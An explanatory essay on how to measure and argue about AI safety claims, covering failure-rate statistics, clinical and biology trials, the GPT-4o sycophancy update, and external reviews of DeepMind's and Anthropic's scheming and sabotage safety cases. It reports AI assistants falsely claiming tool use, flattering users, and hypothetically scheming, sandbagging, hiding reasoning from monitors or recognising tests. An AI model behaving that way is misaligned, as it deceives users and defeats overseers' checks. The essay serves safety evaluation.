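*The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000) works through a medical case of this kind. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects about 1 baby in 250,000. Casey certainly had it if the test never gave false alarms, but her chance of having it was 4.9% if the test gave one in 13,000. If the test also caught 90% of true cases instead of all of them, her chance fell only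 slightly, to 4.5%. When a condition is rare, the false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate.

To correct for both kinds of mistake, a reviewer can relabel a random sample of the flagged replies and a random sample of the unflagged ones:

true rate = (share of replies flagged × share of flags that are real) + (share unflagged × share of unflagged replies that are failures)

In the example, the first part comes to 9 per 100,000 and the second to 1. One person can estimate the first part in a few hours by reading all 109 flags. The second part is harder to estimate because the rule of three applies again. If the reviewer reads 2,000 unflagged replies and finds no failures, the grader could still have missed up to 150 per 100,000.

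Analysts can instead measure the grader's error rates on a separate set of replies that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this type, which for a failure rate is:

true rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the grader catches. Here the formula gives (0.00109 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or 10 per 100,000, which is correct. But the numerator is the difference between two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in the false-positive rate changes the answer a lot. If that rate were 0.09% instead of 0.1%, the answer would be 21 per 100,000, and at 0.11% it would be below zero. Ten false alarms in 10,000 good replies would leave the false-positive rate anywhere between about 0.05% and 0.18%, a range far too wide for a useful estimate. *Validating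 the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) adds that the labelled replies have to represent the ones under study.

For rare failures, it is safer to have a person read every flagged reply to remove the false alarms, then divide the number of confirmed failures by the sensitivity. In the example, this gives an estimate of 9 ÷ 0.9, or 10 failures. With nine confirmed failures in 100,000 replies, the upper bound is still about 17, so the developer could not claim a bound of 10.

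A pessimistic assumption can make an estimate less cautious. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) used the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate of Casey's test. This put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under their best estimate of that rate. Similarly, a developer who assumes that an AI grader has a high false-positive rate subtracts more flags as false and reports a lower rate of harm.

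### What earlier knowledge is worth

All these requirements are calculated as if nobody knew anything about the system before the test. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, raised this objection to Kalra and Paddock, arguing that nobody would develop a self-driving car without many precautions, so it is more useful to ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence. The contributor conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove this way.

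Winkler and colleagues showed how large the effect can be, using the example of a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent caused a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and none of the first 167 patients who received the new one had a reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. They then assumed that, before seeing the data, the new agent's expected risk was also 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the actual risk was below 0.75%. Combining this assumption with the data from the 167 patients gave an upper bound of 0.11%, about one sixteenth as high.

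Most of that improvement comes from the assumption. The probability curve they chose already implied a roughly 90% chance that the new agent was safer than the old one, before anyone had tried it on a patient. Other curves with the same expected risk gave bounds as high as 0.4%, which is still much lower than 1.8%. Sound prior knowledge therefore clearly helps, but a sceptical reader has to examine the assumption as closely as the data.

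If nothing else is known about a system, n hours of testing without a failure give only about even odds of another n hours without one, according to Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). If engineers can justify 95% confidence beforehand that the system has no faults, the same test makes another 10n failure-free hours likely. Aircraft engineers get this prior confidence from understanding the design. A manufacturer can then begin with a small fleet and use each failure-free year to support a longer period with more aircraft. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the first users bear a greater risk.

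They do not think AI developers can currently claim this advantage, because nobody understands how these models work internally well enough to be confident that they contain no faults. The yearly extension also depends on the future resembling the past, which is a poor assumption for a product that its developer updates every few weeks.

Data from an earlier version of the same assistant can also serve as prior knowledge. A developer with 100,000 clean replies from the previous version might count each as a tenth of a new one, and would then need only 20,000 more. This discount is a guess about how similar the versions are. It might be reasonable if only the layout of the chat window changed, but it is harder to justify for a new model, since the rate of lying about tools roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A developer who wants credit for the old data should be able to show how much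 the failure rate in question changed in previous updates.

### Looking where failures are likely

In stratified sampling, the reviewer divides the replies into groups and samples each group separately. This saves work if the failures occur mainly in a small group that the reviewer can identify. If one reply in twenty mentions a search or another tool, the assistant's bound of 10 per 100,000 amounts to 200 per 100,000 for that group. By the rule of three, the reviewer then needs 1,500 clean replies from that group instead of 30,000 from the full set.

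The saving depends on how the reviewer groups the replies. If the reviewer reads only replies for which the log contains a tool call, the worst failures, in which the assistant invents a search, will all go unread because they involve no tool call. Sorting by what the reply says avoids this, provided that the sorting catches indirect wording such as "I looked into it". The replies may still come from too few customers. Sorting by topic may save very little for a failure that can occur in any kind of reply, such as an insult.

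A tester can also try to provoke the failure instead of waiting for it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares the two approaches. Suppose a certain attack succeeds against 90% of models that have a weakness and 10% of those that do not. One failed attack then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by nine. A tester using a fixed set of prompts to decide whether the failure rate is 100 or 50 per 100,000 would need about 4,400 clean answers to shift the odds as much. An attack that succeeds equally often against both kinds of model provides no evidence, however high its success rate.

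These percentages are illustrative, and testers rarely know the real ones. As with OpenAI's deliberately hard prompts, provoking a failure also doesn't show how often customers will encounter one.

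## Trial deployments with outside users

A developer can estimate how often customers will encounter failures by letting some of them use the system before general release. These trials differ in who is affected by the system's mistakes and in what they measure.

| Form | Whom the system can affect | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Nobody: the system handles real cases, but no one acts on its output | What the system would have advised |
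| Selected testers | The testers and anyone who depends on their work | Faults that attentive users notice |
| Staged release | A small share of users, which grows if nothing goes wrong | Failures in ordinary use |
| A/B comparison | Users who get the new version by chance while others keep the old one | Differences in what the product already records, such as ratings |
| Randomised trial | People whom chance assigns to use the system or do without it | The effect on an outcome that the researchers chose beforehand |

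An A/B comparison also assigns people by chance, so statistically it is a randomised trial. Companies usually run one quickly, to decide whether to ship an update. A medical-style trial takes longer because researchers have to follow people until the outcome that matters has had time to occur.

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has used several of these forms on one tool, AI Consult. The tool sends a clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o model at set points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a warning that the clinician must acknowledge, but the clinician still makes every decision.

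*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that Penda began in 2024 with a version of its decision support tool that gave advice only on request. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 random cases and rated none of the advice as harmful in the 99 with enough documentation to judge. By the rule of three, the true rate of harmful advice could still be as high as 3% of cases.

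Live use of the next version revealed a fault that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, it replied so slowly that its advice often came too late, and Penda had to re-engineer the software. Commey (2026) likewise writes in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* that tests before release catch the failures developers already know about, while live evaluation finds the ones they did not expect.

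In the first month, clinicians who could see the red alerts left almost as many unresolved as colleagues whose alerts the software hid. Shadow running would not have shown what clinicians do with the advice, and anyone with only the shadow records might have counted all those alerts as mistakes prevented.

### What to settle before the trial starts

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (Morley, Morton and colleagues, 2021) recommends that developers of medical AI define the intended outcomes, preferably in public, before they start building, so that nobody can switch to more convenient ones later. A trial meant to support a safety claim also needs several other decisions made in advance.

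Suppose the developer of the imaginary assistant gives version 1 to 40 companies for a month. Before the trial, it has to write down the claim it is testing, which is that at most 10 of every 100,000 replies falsely report a search or other tool use. Otherwise it could decide afterwards that the trial was about customer satisfaction. It also has to define the outcome it will count, or it could count only the false reports that customers complained about, which would be very few.

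A trial needs a comparison group if the harm it measures could also happen without the AI system. Treatment can fail with or without an AI tool, so a clinic that sees it fail in 2% of patients cannot tell whether the tool caused any of those failures unless it also knows what happened to similar patients treated without the tool. Counting an assistant's false statements requires no comparison group, because the assistant made all of them.

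The plan should specify which customers will take part and how much use, or exposure, the trial needs. Companies that volunteer for early access may have unusually reliable search tools, in which case the result is weak evidence about other customers. Exposure matters because "no incidents in a month" could describe 500 replies or 5 million. The developer can work out how much exposure it needs, in customers as well as replies, from the calculations for a claimed failure rate.

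Assessors should be independent of the developer and, if the trial compares two versions, should not know which one produced each reply. An assessor who wants the product to pass will tend to excuse borderline replies, such as "I looked into it".

A stopping rule sets when the trial ends. An assistant that fails at twice the claimed maximum rate still has an 82% chance of producing its first 1,000 replies without a failure, so a developer that can stop at any time can usually stop before a failure occurs. The rule should also set how much harm would end the trial early, because that decision is harder to make fairly once a launch date is near.

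The developer should commit to publishing the result whatever it is. If the true failure rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, a trial of 30,000 independent replies has a 5% chance of finding no failures. A developer that ran 14 such trials would have about an even chance of getting at least one trial with no failures. If it published only that one, readers would not know about the other 13.

### Two trials in the Nairobi clinics

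From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version of AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of its 15 clinics in Nairobi County. The tool ran in shadow mode for the other half. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to 57 clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to 49 who did not. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda.

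OpenAI selected a panel of 108 physicians, who rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which group a visit came from, or that the study was about an AI tool. The main results cover the last seven weeks, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 22% to 41% |
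| Choice of tests | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% |

Errors remained common. The published figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%.

The physicians often disagreed about whether a note showed an error, but random disagreement usually hides a real difference rather than creating a false one. A bigger concern is that they judged the notes without seeing the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters per visit by the end compared with 490, and a fuller note can make the same care look better. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes, it found a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the physicians' 13%. Korom and colleagues suggest this could be because a language model had also been checking the notes as clinicians wrote them.

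The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 61% of patients did not respond to the follow-up call.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Reviewers concluded that the tool's advice had not caused harm in any of these cases. In three, however, it had failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician used an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. One patient in each group died. In the AI group, an infant with fever and low oxygen died even though the tool had recommended giving oxygen. Red alerts were not yet reliably visible, so it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. In the other group, a young adult with chest pain died after the tool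 had raised several red alerts in shadow mode, where the clinician could not see them.

A second trial of the tool began four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Three of the 15 authors were from Penda and none were from OpenAI. The global health nonprofit PATH sponsored the trial and the Gates Foundation funded it, according to WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

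The researchers registered the trial and used a more direct measure than note quality. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, for example because the patient had died or still had symptoms. The researchers lost track of only about 1% of patients.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group (95% interval, 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment probably changed the direction of the result because the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other group, while another supplied 90 to the AI group and 585 to the other. WEMU reported the adjusted result as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the unadjusted failure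 rate was slightly higher in the AI group.

This result makes a large increase in treatment failures at these clinics unlikely, so it is better evidence for safety than for a benefit, which it does not establish. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The trial is weaker evidence about rare harms. There were 33 serious adverse events in the whole trial, including six deaths, and an independent review attributed none of them to the tool. Even if the review was right every time, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 64 serious harms per 100,000 patients. The true limit is higher, because only 52 clinicians treated the patients in the AI group. An expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with red alerts and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

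The second trial also gives reason to doubt that notes are a good measure of care. Reviewers again preferred the notes of clinicians who had the tool, and these clinicians were more likely to record an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. But the trial found no difference in correct antibiotic use or in new diagnoses of high blood pressure. Those comparisons were fairly imprecise, especially the one for antibiotics, which involved only 315 patients with a fever. Some clinicians in the comparison group may also have learned from the tool during the first study, which would have narrowed any difference.

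The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports the better decisions in its headline and the lack of a significant change in patient outcomes below it. Both statements are accurate, but readers can tell that only the second is the main result because the researchers had named a primary outcome.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

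Some safety claims are about misuse. For example, a developer might claim that its model would not make a beginner much more likely to produce a dangerous virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of that claim that was safer to study, using 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI tools.

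For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome measured was success in three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so the trial tested what people could learn from the models, not how well the safeguards worked.

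The design met most of the conditions for a trial that can support a safety claim. The researchers registered the trial before the participants began and fixed the analysis plan before they learned who was in which group. Two coordinators collected the samples and mixed them so the assessors could not tell which group a sample came from. Two funders, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, each had a representative on the advisory board. These representatives advised on parts of the design but had no authority over it.

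Four people in the AI group completed all three tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 2.62. This is consistent with anything from the models cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because only nine people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had consulted experts and run pilot tests before the trial, and had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

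Likelihood ratios lead to a similar conclusion. If each hypothesis is given the baseline success rate that best fits the result, the result is about 2.6 times as probable if the models made no difference as it is if they doubled the success rate. Someone who initially considered those two possibilities equally likely should now think "no difference" is 72% likely. This supports the safety claim somewhat, but much less than "no significant difference" might suggest.

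Other results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group did better in cell culture (69% succeeded, compared with 55%), and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis that pooled all the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with AI, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

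The result also dates quickly. GPT-5 became available when about two weeks of the trial remained, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The participants therefore did most of their work with older models, which often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents. A model that didn't make those mistakes might help far more with assembling DNA. People are also getting better at using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

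### When a trial measures the wrong outcome

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, its later account of the failure, reports that the update's offline tests generally looked good and that the small number of users in the A/B comparison seemed to like the new model. OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt that it was "slightly off". They were mostly concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

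A larger A/B comparison would not have revealed the problem. Many people enjoy flattery, so adding users would only have made OpenAI more confident that people liked the update. The comparison did not measure whether the replies were good for them. User approval had also helped to cause the problem, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model. OpenAI later admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

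In the first Nairobi study, patients whose clinicians had prescribed inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere afterwards (7.9%, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients were reacting to whether they had got the medicine they felt they needed. A clinic that measured safety by return visits or loyalty would have rated inappropriate prescribing as safer.

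OpenAI could have asked independent readers to judge a random sample of replies for unwarranted agreement, or followed users for long enough to see how the conversations affected them. But it would first have had to see sycophancy as something to measure. It had discussed the risk for some time but did not require the model to pass a test for it before release.

It is less clear how OpenAI should have responded to the testers' doubts. In hindsight they were the best warning it had, and OpenAI accepts that it should have paid more attention to them. But testers may have similar vague doubts about many harmless updates. How much weight these doubts deserve depends on how often they prove justified, which OpenAI could measure by recording testers' doubts about every update and checking them against later problems. Even without that record, a short delay to investigate would have been much less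 disruptive than withdrawing the update.

### From a trial to general release

Even a good trial covers particular people for a limited time, and the people who use the product after release may be quite different. The biology trial recruited paid volunteers in the Boston area, 81% of whom were undergraduates. In the second Nairobi trial, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients declined, so the participants were probably typical of those clinics' patients. But all the clinics belonged to one chain, which had years of experience with digital medical tools. An A/B comparison or a staged release can avoid relying on volunteers if the developer chooses users at random from everyone who uses the product.

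Choosing trial participants at random does not help much with attackers. Few people will look for ways around an assistant's safeguards while it is available only to 40 companies under contract. After general release, far more people have a reason to try, and anyone who finds a method that works can post it for others to copy, so the failure rate may rise suddenly. If nobody attacked the system during the trial, weak safeguards would have produced the same clean result as strong ones, so the result is no evidence of how well the safeguards resist attacks.

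People also change how they use a system as they get used to it. In the first Nairobi study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check raised a red alert fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, apparently because clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Over the same period, the clinicians who ignored the most red alerts improved somewhat and then slipped back. In a longer deployment, clinicians who have had good advice for a year may stop checking it, and the occasional unsafe suggestion would then do more damage even though the tool had not changed.

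Trial users often get more help than later customers will. Penda appointed enthusiastic clinicians at each clinic to coach their colleagues, tracked how often each clinician left red alerts unresolved, and showed clinicians how they ranked. Treatment errors fell by only 4% in the first month, before this effort began (with an interval from a 3% rise to an 11% fall), and by 13% in the main period. Penda also made the tool faster during that first month, so coaching may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) calls Penda's efforts crucial to getting clinicians to use the tool. A supplier with thousands of customers may not be able to offer this much support.

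These differences do not always make a trial look too favourable. Early users may get a worse product than later ones. During the first two weeks in Nairobi, about 13% of clinicians' ratings of the tool's advice were negative. After Penda revised its instructions to the model, the weekly figure was between 4% and 7%. The biology trial may also have underestimated what someone with more practice using AI could achieve.

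A developer can narrow the gap by releasing the product in stages, measuring the same outcome at each stage and setting a limit on failures that would stop the next one. Each stage should last long enough for slow harms to appear. For a product as large as ChatGPT, even the early stages involve many people, since 1% of 500 million weekly users is 5 million. The developer also needs a quick way to withdraw the product, and should not assume that attackers will appear before the last stage.

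### Whether it is right to expose people

A trial exposes some people to a risk before anyone knows how large it is, and often they have not really chosen to take it. Users may not know that an A/B comparison is under way. In the first Nairobi study, the ethics committee required no consent from patients beyond Penda's general form, because the study used routine records and did not change the care they would have received during the rollout.

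For ordinary, limited harms, this objection is a reason to run trials carefully but a poor reason to skip them. If a developer releases the product without a trial, everyone faces the same risk at once, with less monitoring. The developer can start with the methods that expose the fewest people, as Penda did when it reviewed 100 cases before the wider rollout.

People who go without the system may be at risk too. The young adult with chest pain was in the group for which the software hid alerts, and Korom and colleagues think the alerts might have prevented the lapse in care if the clinician had seen and followed them. Nobody knew at the time whether the tool did more good than harm, which is the usual justification for withholding a treatment from half the people in a trial. That justification weakens as results come in, so a trial needs a rule for stopping early if one group is clearly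 doing better. Penda's staff quickly reviewed every adverse event during the first study, but the paper gives no level of harm or benefit at which they would have stopped.

It would be unethical to test for catastrophic harms directly, for example by running a trial in which success means that a beginner has made a dangerous virus. Hong and colleagues instead used a harmless virus, supplied the materials and split the work into separate tasks. These precautions made the trial acceptable but limited it to laboratory skills. It could not show whether a participant could have obtained the materials, set up a laboratory and carried out the whole process alone.

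## Outside reviewers who try to defeat the safety argument

When a developer cannot run a direct trial, it has to argue from indirect evidence. In an adversarial review, outsiders look for reasons why that argument fails.

Red teaming differs from adversarial review because a red team attacks the system. It might try to provoke the imaginary assistant into reporting a search that it never ran. An adversarial reviewer may never use the assistant. The reviewer supposes that every figure in the developer's evidence is correct and asks whether that evidence shows that at most 10 of every 100,000 replies contain such a report. If a red team gets the system to do something that the argument rules out, reviewers can use the result. A red team that finds nothing gives them much less evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby group red teaming with random testing and other methods that examine a system only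 from the outside. In their view, these methods "deliver very low confidence".

### Claims, arguments and defeaters

A safety case in CAE notation has its main claim at the top and its evidence at the bottom. Simpler claims connect the two, and an argument at each step explains why the lower claims justify the higher one. The assistant's developer might reason as follows:

1. In a trial, a checker compared 40,000 replies, each from a different user, with the log of tool calls and found no false reports of tool use.
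2. By the rule of three, the rate of false reports in the trial was therefore at most 7.5 per 100,000 replies.
3. The public will use the same version in the same way, so the rate in the first three months after release will be at most 10 per 100,000.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. One is a rebutting defeater, which is a reason to believe that a conclusion is false. If reviewers found nine false reports in 20,000 replies from the first week after release, that would be a rebutting defeater, because an assistant at the claimed limit would produce only two on average.

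An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true. For example, if the checker catches only 60% of false reports, the upper bound for the trial is 12.5 per 100,000 and the argument fails at its second step. The developer can refute this defeater by testing the checker on known false reports and showing that it catches at least 75% of them. If a rebutting defeater survives scrutiny, the developer must change the system or the claim, whereas an undercutting one may need only better evidence.

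Some researchers use three categories of defeater. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) uses "undercutting" only for faults in the reasoning and "undermining" for reasons to distrust the evidence, such as an incomplete log.

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby introduced a method that includes a search for defeaters. Their method requires the lower claims at each step to guarantee the higher one, so the developer must write down any condition the step depends on. In the example, the third step depends on trial users resembling the public and on the version staying the same. Anyone who doubts a condition attaches a defeater to it. The developer must then refute the defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. Refuted defeaters stay on file so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can see how the developer answered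 it.

These rules mainly guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0*, accept that people who judge an ordinary safety case are prone to it. They also describe a reversed argument, which starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute it.

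### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro has two parts. The first is that a misaligned model, one whose aims differ from its developer's, could cause severe harm only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it can act on. The second, based on tests, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

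The six reviewers behind *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* each spent about one day a week on the review for three months. Some had never worked on a safety case before. Robin Bloomfield, one of the authors, had helped create the method they used, so the review was also a demonstration of that method. The team had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the meaning of its main claim before the project began and could comment on a draft near the end.

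The reviewers first read the safety case separately and wrote down their doubts. Between them, they had already noticed many of the problems they later developed in detail, and those with more relevant experience had noticed more.

The reviewers then looked for missing definitions. They had to define severe harm themselves, and they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had published it as research. As worded, the main claim ruled out every kind of severe harm from a misaligned model, but the supporting text dealt only with harm through scheming. The reviewers also drew up their own model of a deployed system, with 11 components that included memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. They concluded that Google DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model.

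To check whether the argument had left anything out, the reviewers made their own list of risk pathways, the ways a model used inside the company could lead to severe harm. Some of these don't require the model to scheme. An engineer might approve a coding assistant's change that passes the automated checks and then brings down cloud services used by hospitals and payment companies. Staff might also delegate so much work to AI that nobody understands the systems well enough to notice a fault. Either could cause severe harm even if the tests of stealth and situational awareness were accurate. The reviewers suggest that Google DeepMind limit its claim to scheming, which would answer this objection but also make clear to readers that the other risks need a separate argument.

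The reviewers also searched for counter-examples to a premise of the first branch, that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. They considered two especially clear:

- On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the losses at $2 billion or more in the UK alone.
- On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. The firm lost more than $460 million.

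At each company, disaster followed from one change that ordinary controls failed to stop, and nobody needed exceptional stealth. This suggests that a misaligned model with the right access might not need it either.

The strength of these examples against the argument depends on the definition of severe harm. Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. The CrowdStrike outage exceeded it, but Google DeepMind has elsewhere described severe harm as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and might not count an outage that companies could repair. Both events were accidents, and overseers may be better at catching sabotage than mistakes, but the safety case contained little evidence of this. Its diagram of the argument listed "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees.

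Two members of the team then checked the logic of every step, each taking one branch and criticising the other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, ten of which Google DeepMind had already noted. Google DeepMind had called its own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold for the near future. It did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

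The tests also provided less evidence than one would expect from their number. Nine of the eleven situational awareness tests essentially checked whether the model would notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. They thought only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support.

Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case does not justify its conclusion. The first is that tests of behaviour cannot establish that a model lacks an ability, partly because the model might underperform on purpose. The second is that the safety case relies on human oversight without describing it in practical terms, and that AI systems work faster than employees and can produce more than people have time to check. The third is that the safety case covers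 only the product, with no evidence about how the company controls changes, protects its tests from tampering or resists commercial pressure.

Barrett and colleagues judged the safety case by the standard for a deployment decision and concluded that it had important gaps for a decision with such high stakes. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they attributed the gaps to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular. If Google DeepMind meant the document as exploratory research, the company had not tried to provide much of what the reviewers found missing.

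### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, had much closer contact with the developer whose argument it reviewed. In 2025, Anthropic wrote a report on the sabotage risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning the risk that a model's own misaligned actions contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. It considered nine pathways to such a catastrophe and based its argument on three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next.

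METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes exchanges with Anthropic from 20 August to late October. Anthropic gave METR the full text of its report, including the passages it planned to remove before publication. Anthropic also shared a draft review by one of its internal teams, sample data from its alignment tests and the evidence behind an earlier decision about how autonomously Opus 4 could act. METR asked further questions in writing and in calls.

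METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, a list of assumptions that its assessment would depend on. For each one, Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm the assumption and briefly explain its answer. The list included these assumptions:

- Nobody had trained or modified the model in a way that would silently reduce the abilities under assessment.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.
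- Monitoring that should have caught the model underperforming on purpose had found no sign of it during training.
- Anthropic had withheld nothing that researchers would consider essential for estimating the most the model could do.

A checklist like this makes it harder for a developer to mislead reviewers by carefully leaving things out, because a false confirmation would be a plain misstatement. METR asked Anthropic to let its own employees see the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. METR also arranged to interview employees who had not seen the answers. By publication, it had interviewed only one and had noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

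Anthropic first indicated that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, and people monitoring its reasoning would then see nothing wrong. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report as a result.

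METR graded 16 claims in the report on whether the reasoning was rigorous, whether Anthropic had given enough information and whether METR agreed. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, which concerned hidden reasoning and dangerous goals. It also rated each of its objections as minor, significant or critical. Minor issues were very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. Significant issues created real uncertainty about a particular claim but did not overturn the main conclusion, while critical issues would probably have overturned it. METR found no critical issues.

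An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the final version listed 3 and 9. The drop is a rough measure of how much the report improved, because some of the remaining issues were new and Anthropic had dealt with others that METR raised in conversation.

METR disagreed mainly with Anthropic's argument that Opus 4 could hardly conceal a bad motive without planning the concealment in its written reasoning. METR replied that training could have made concealment a habit that needs no planning. The model might also recognise tests without writing that down, which would make its good behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring. METR considered this unlikely, given its experience with earlier models and the limited abilities of Opus 4, and lowered its confidence only slightly. That answer works only for a fairly weak model, so Anthropic would need a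 better one for a much more capable successor.

METR ended up agreeing with Anthropic that the risk was very low.

### What access added and what distance added

| | Google DeepMind's safety case | Anthropic's risk report |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' material | Published documents | Full drafts, internal documents, written answers and interviews |
| Contact with the developer | A clarification at the start and a chance to comment on a draft | Repeated questions and revisions over two months |
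| Timing | After publication | Before publication |
| Result | Important gaps in the argument | Agreement with the conclusion, with 3 significant and 9 minor issues |

METR's access let it correct a factual error that readers of the published report could not have found, and compare the public version with the full one. METR confirmed that Anthropic had marked its redactions accurately and thought they were justified. It recommended that Anthropic summarise some of the removed material on how its models differed, and the public report included more detail as a result. METR has since extended this kind of work to four companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

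The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case could do none of this. Some of their defeaters may have good answers in documents they never saw. They also spent much of their time reconstructing material a developer would normally supply. They say that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for what was missing.

However, they questioned the framing of the argument more deeply than METR did. They asked whether severe harm requires stealth, and whether test results can justify a deployment without evidence about the company. METR mostly worked within Anthropic's definition of sabotage and its list of nine pathways, and judged the nine sufficient. It objected, though, that two of them neglected the danger of a model steering safety research in the wrong direction.

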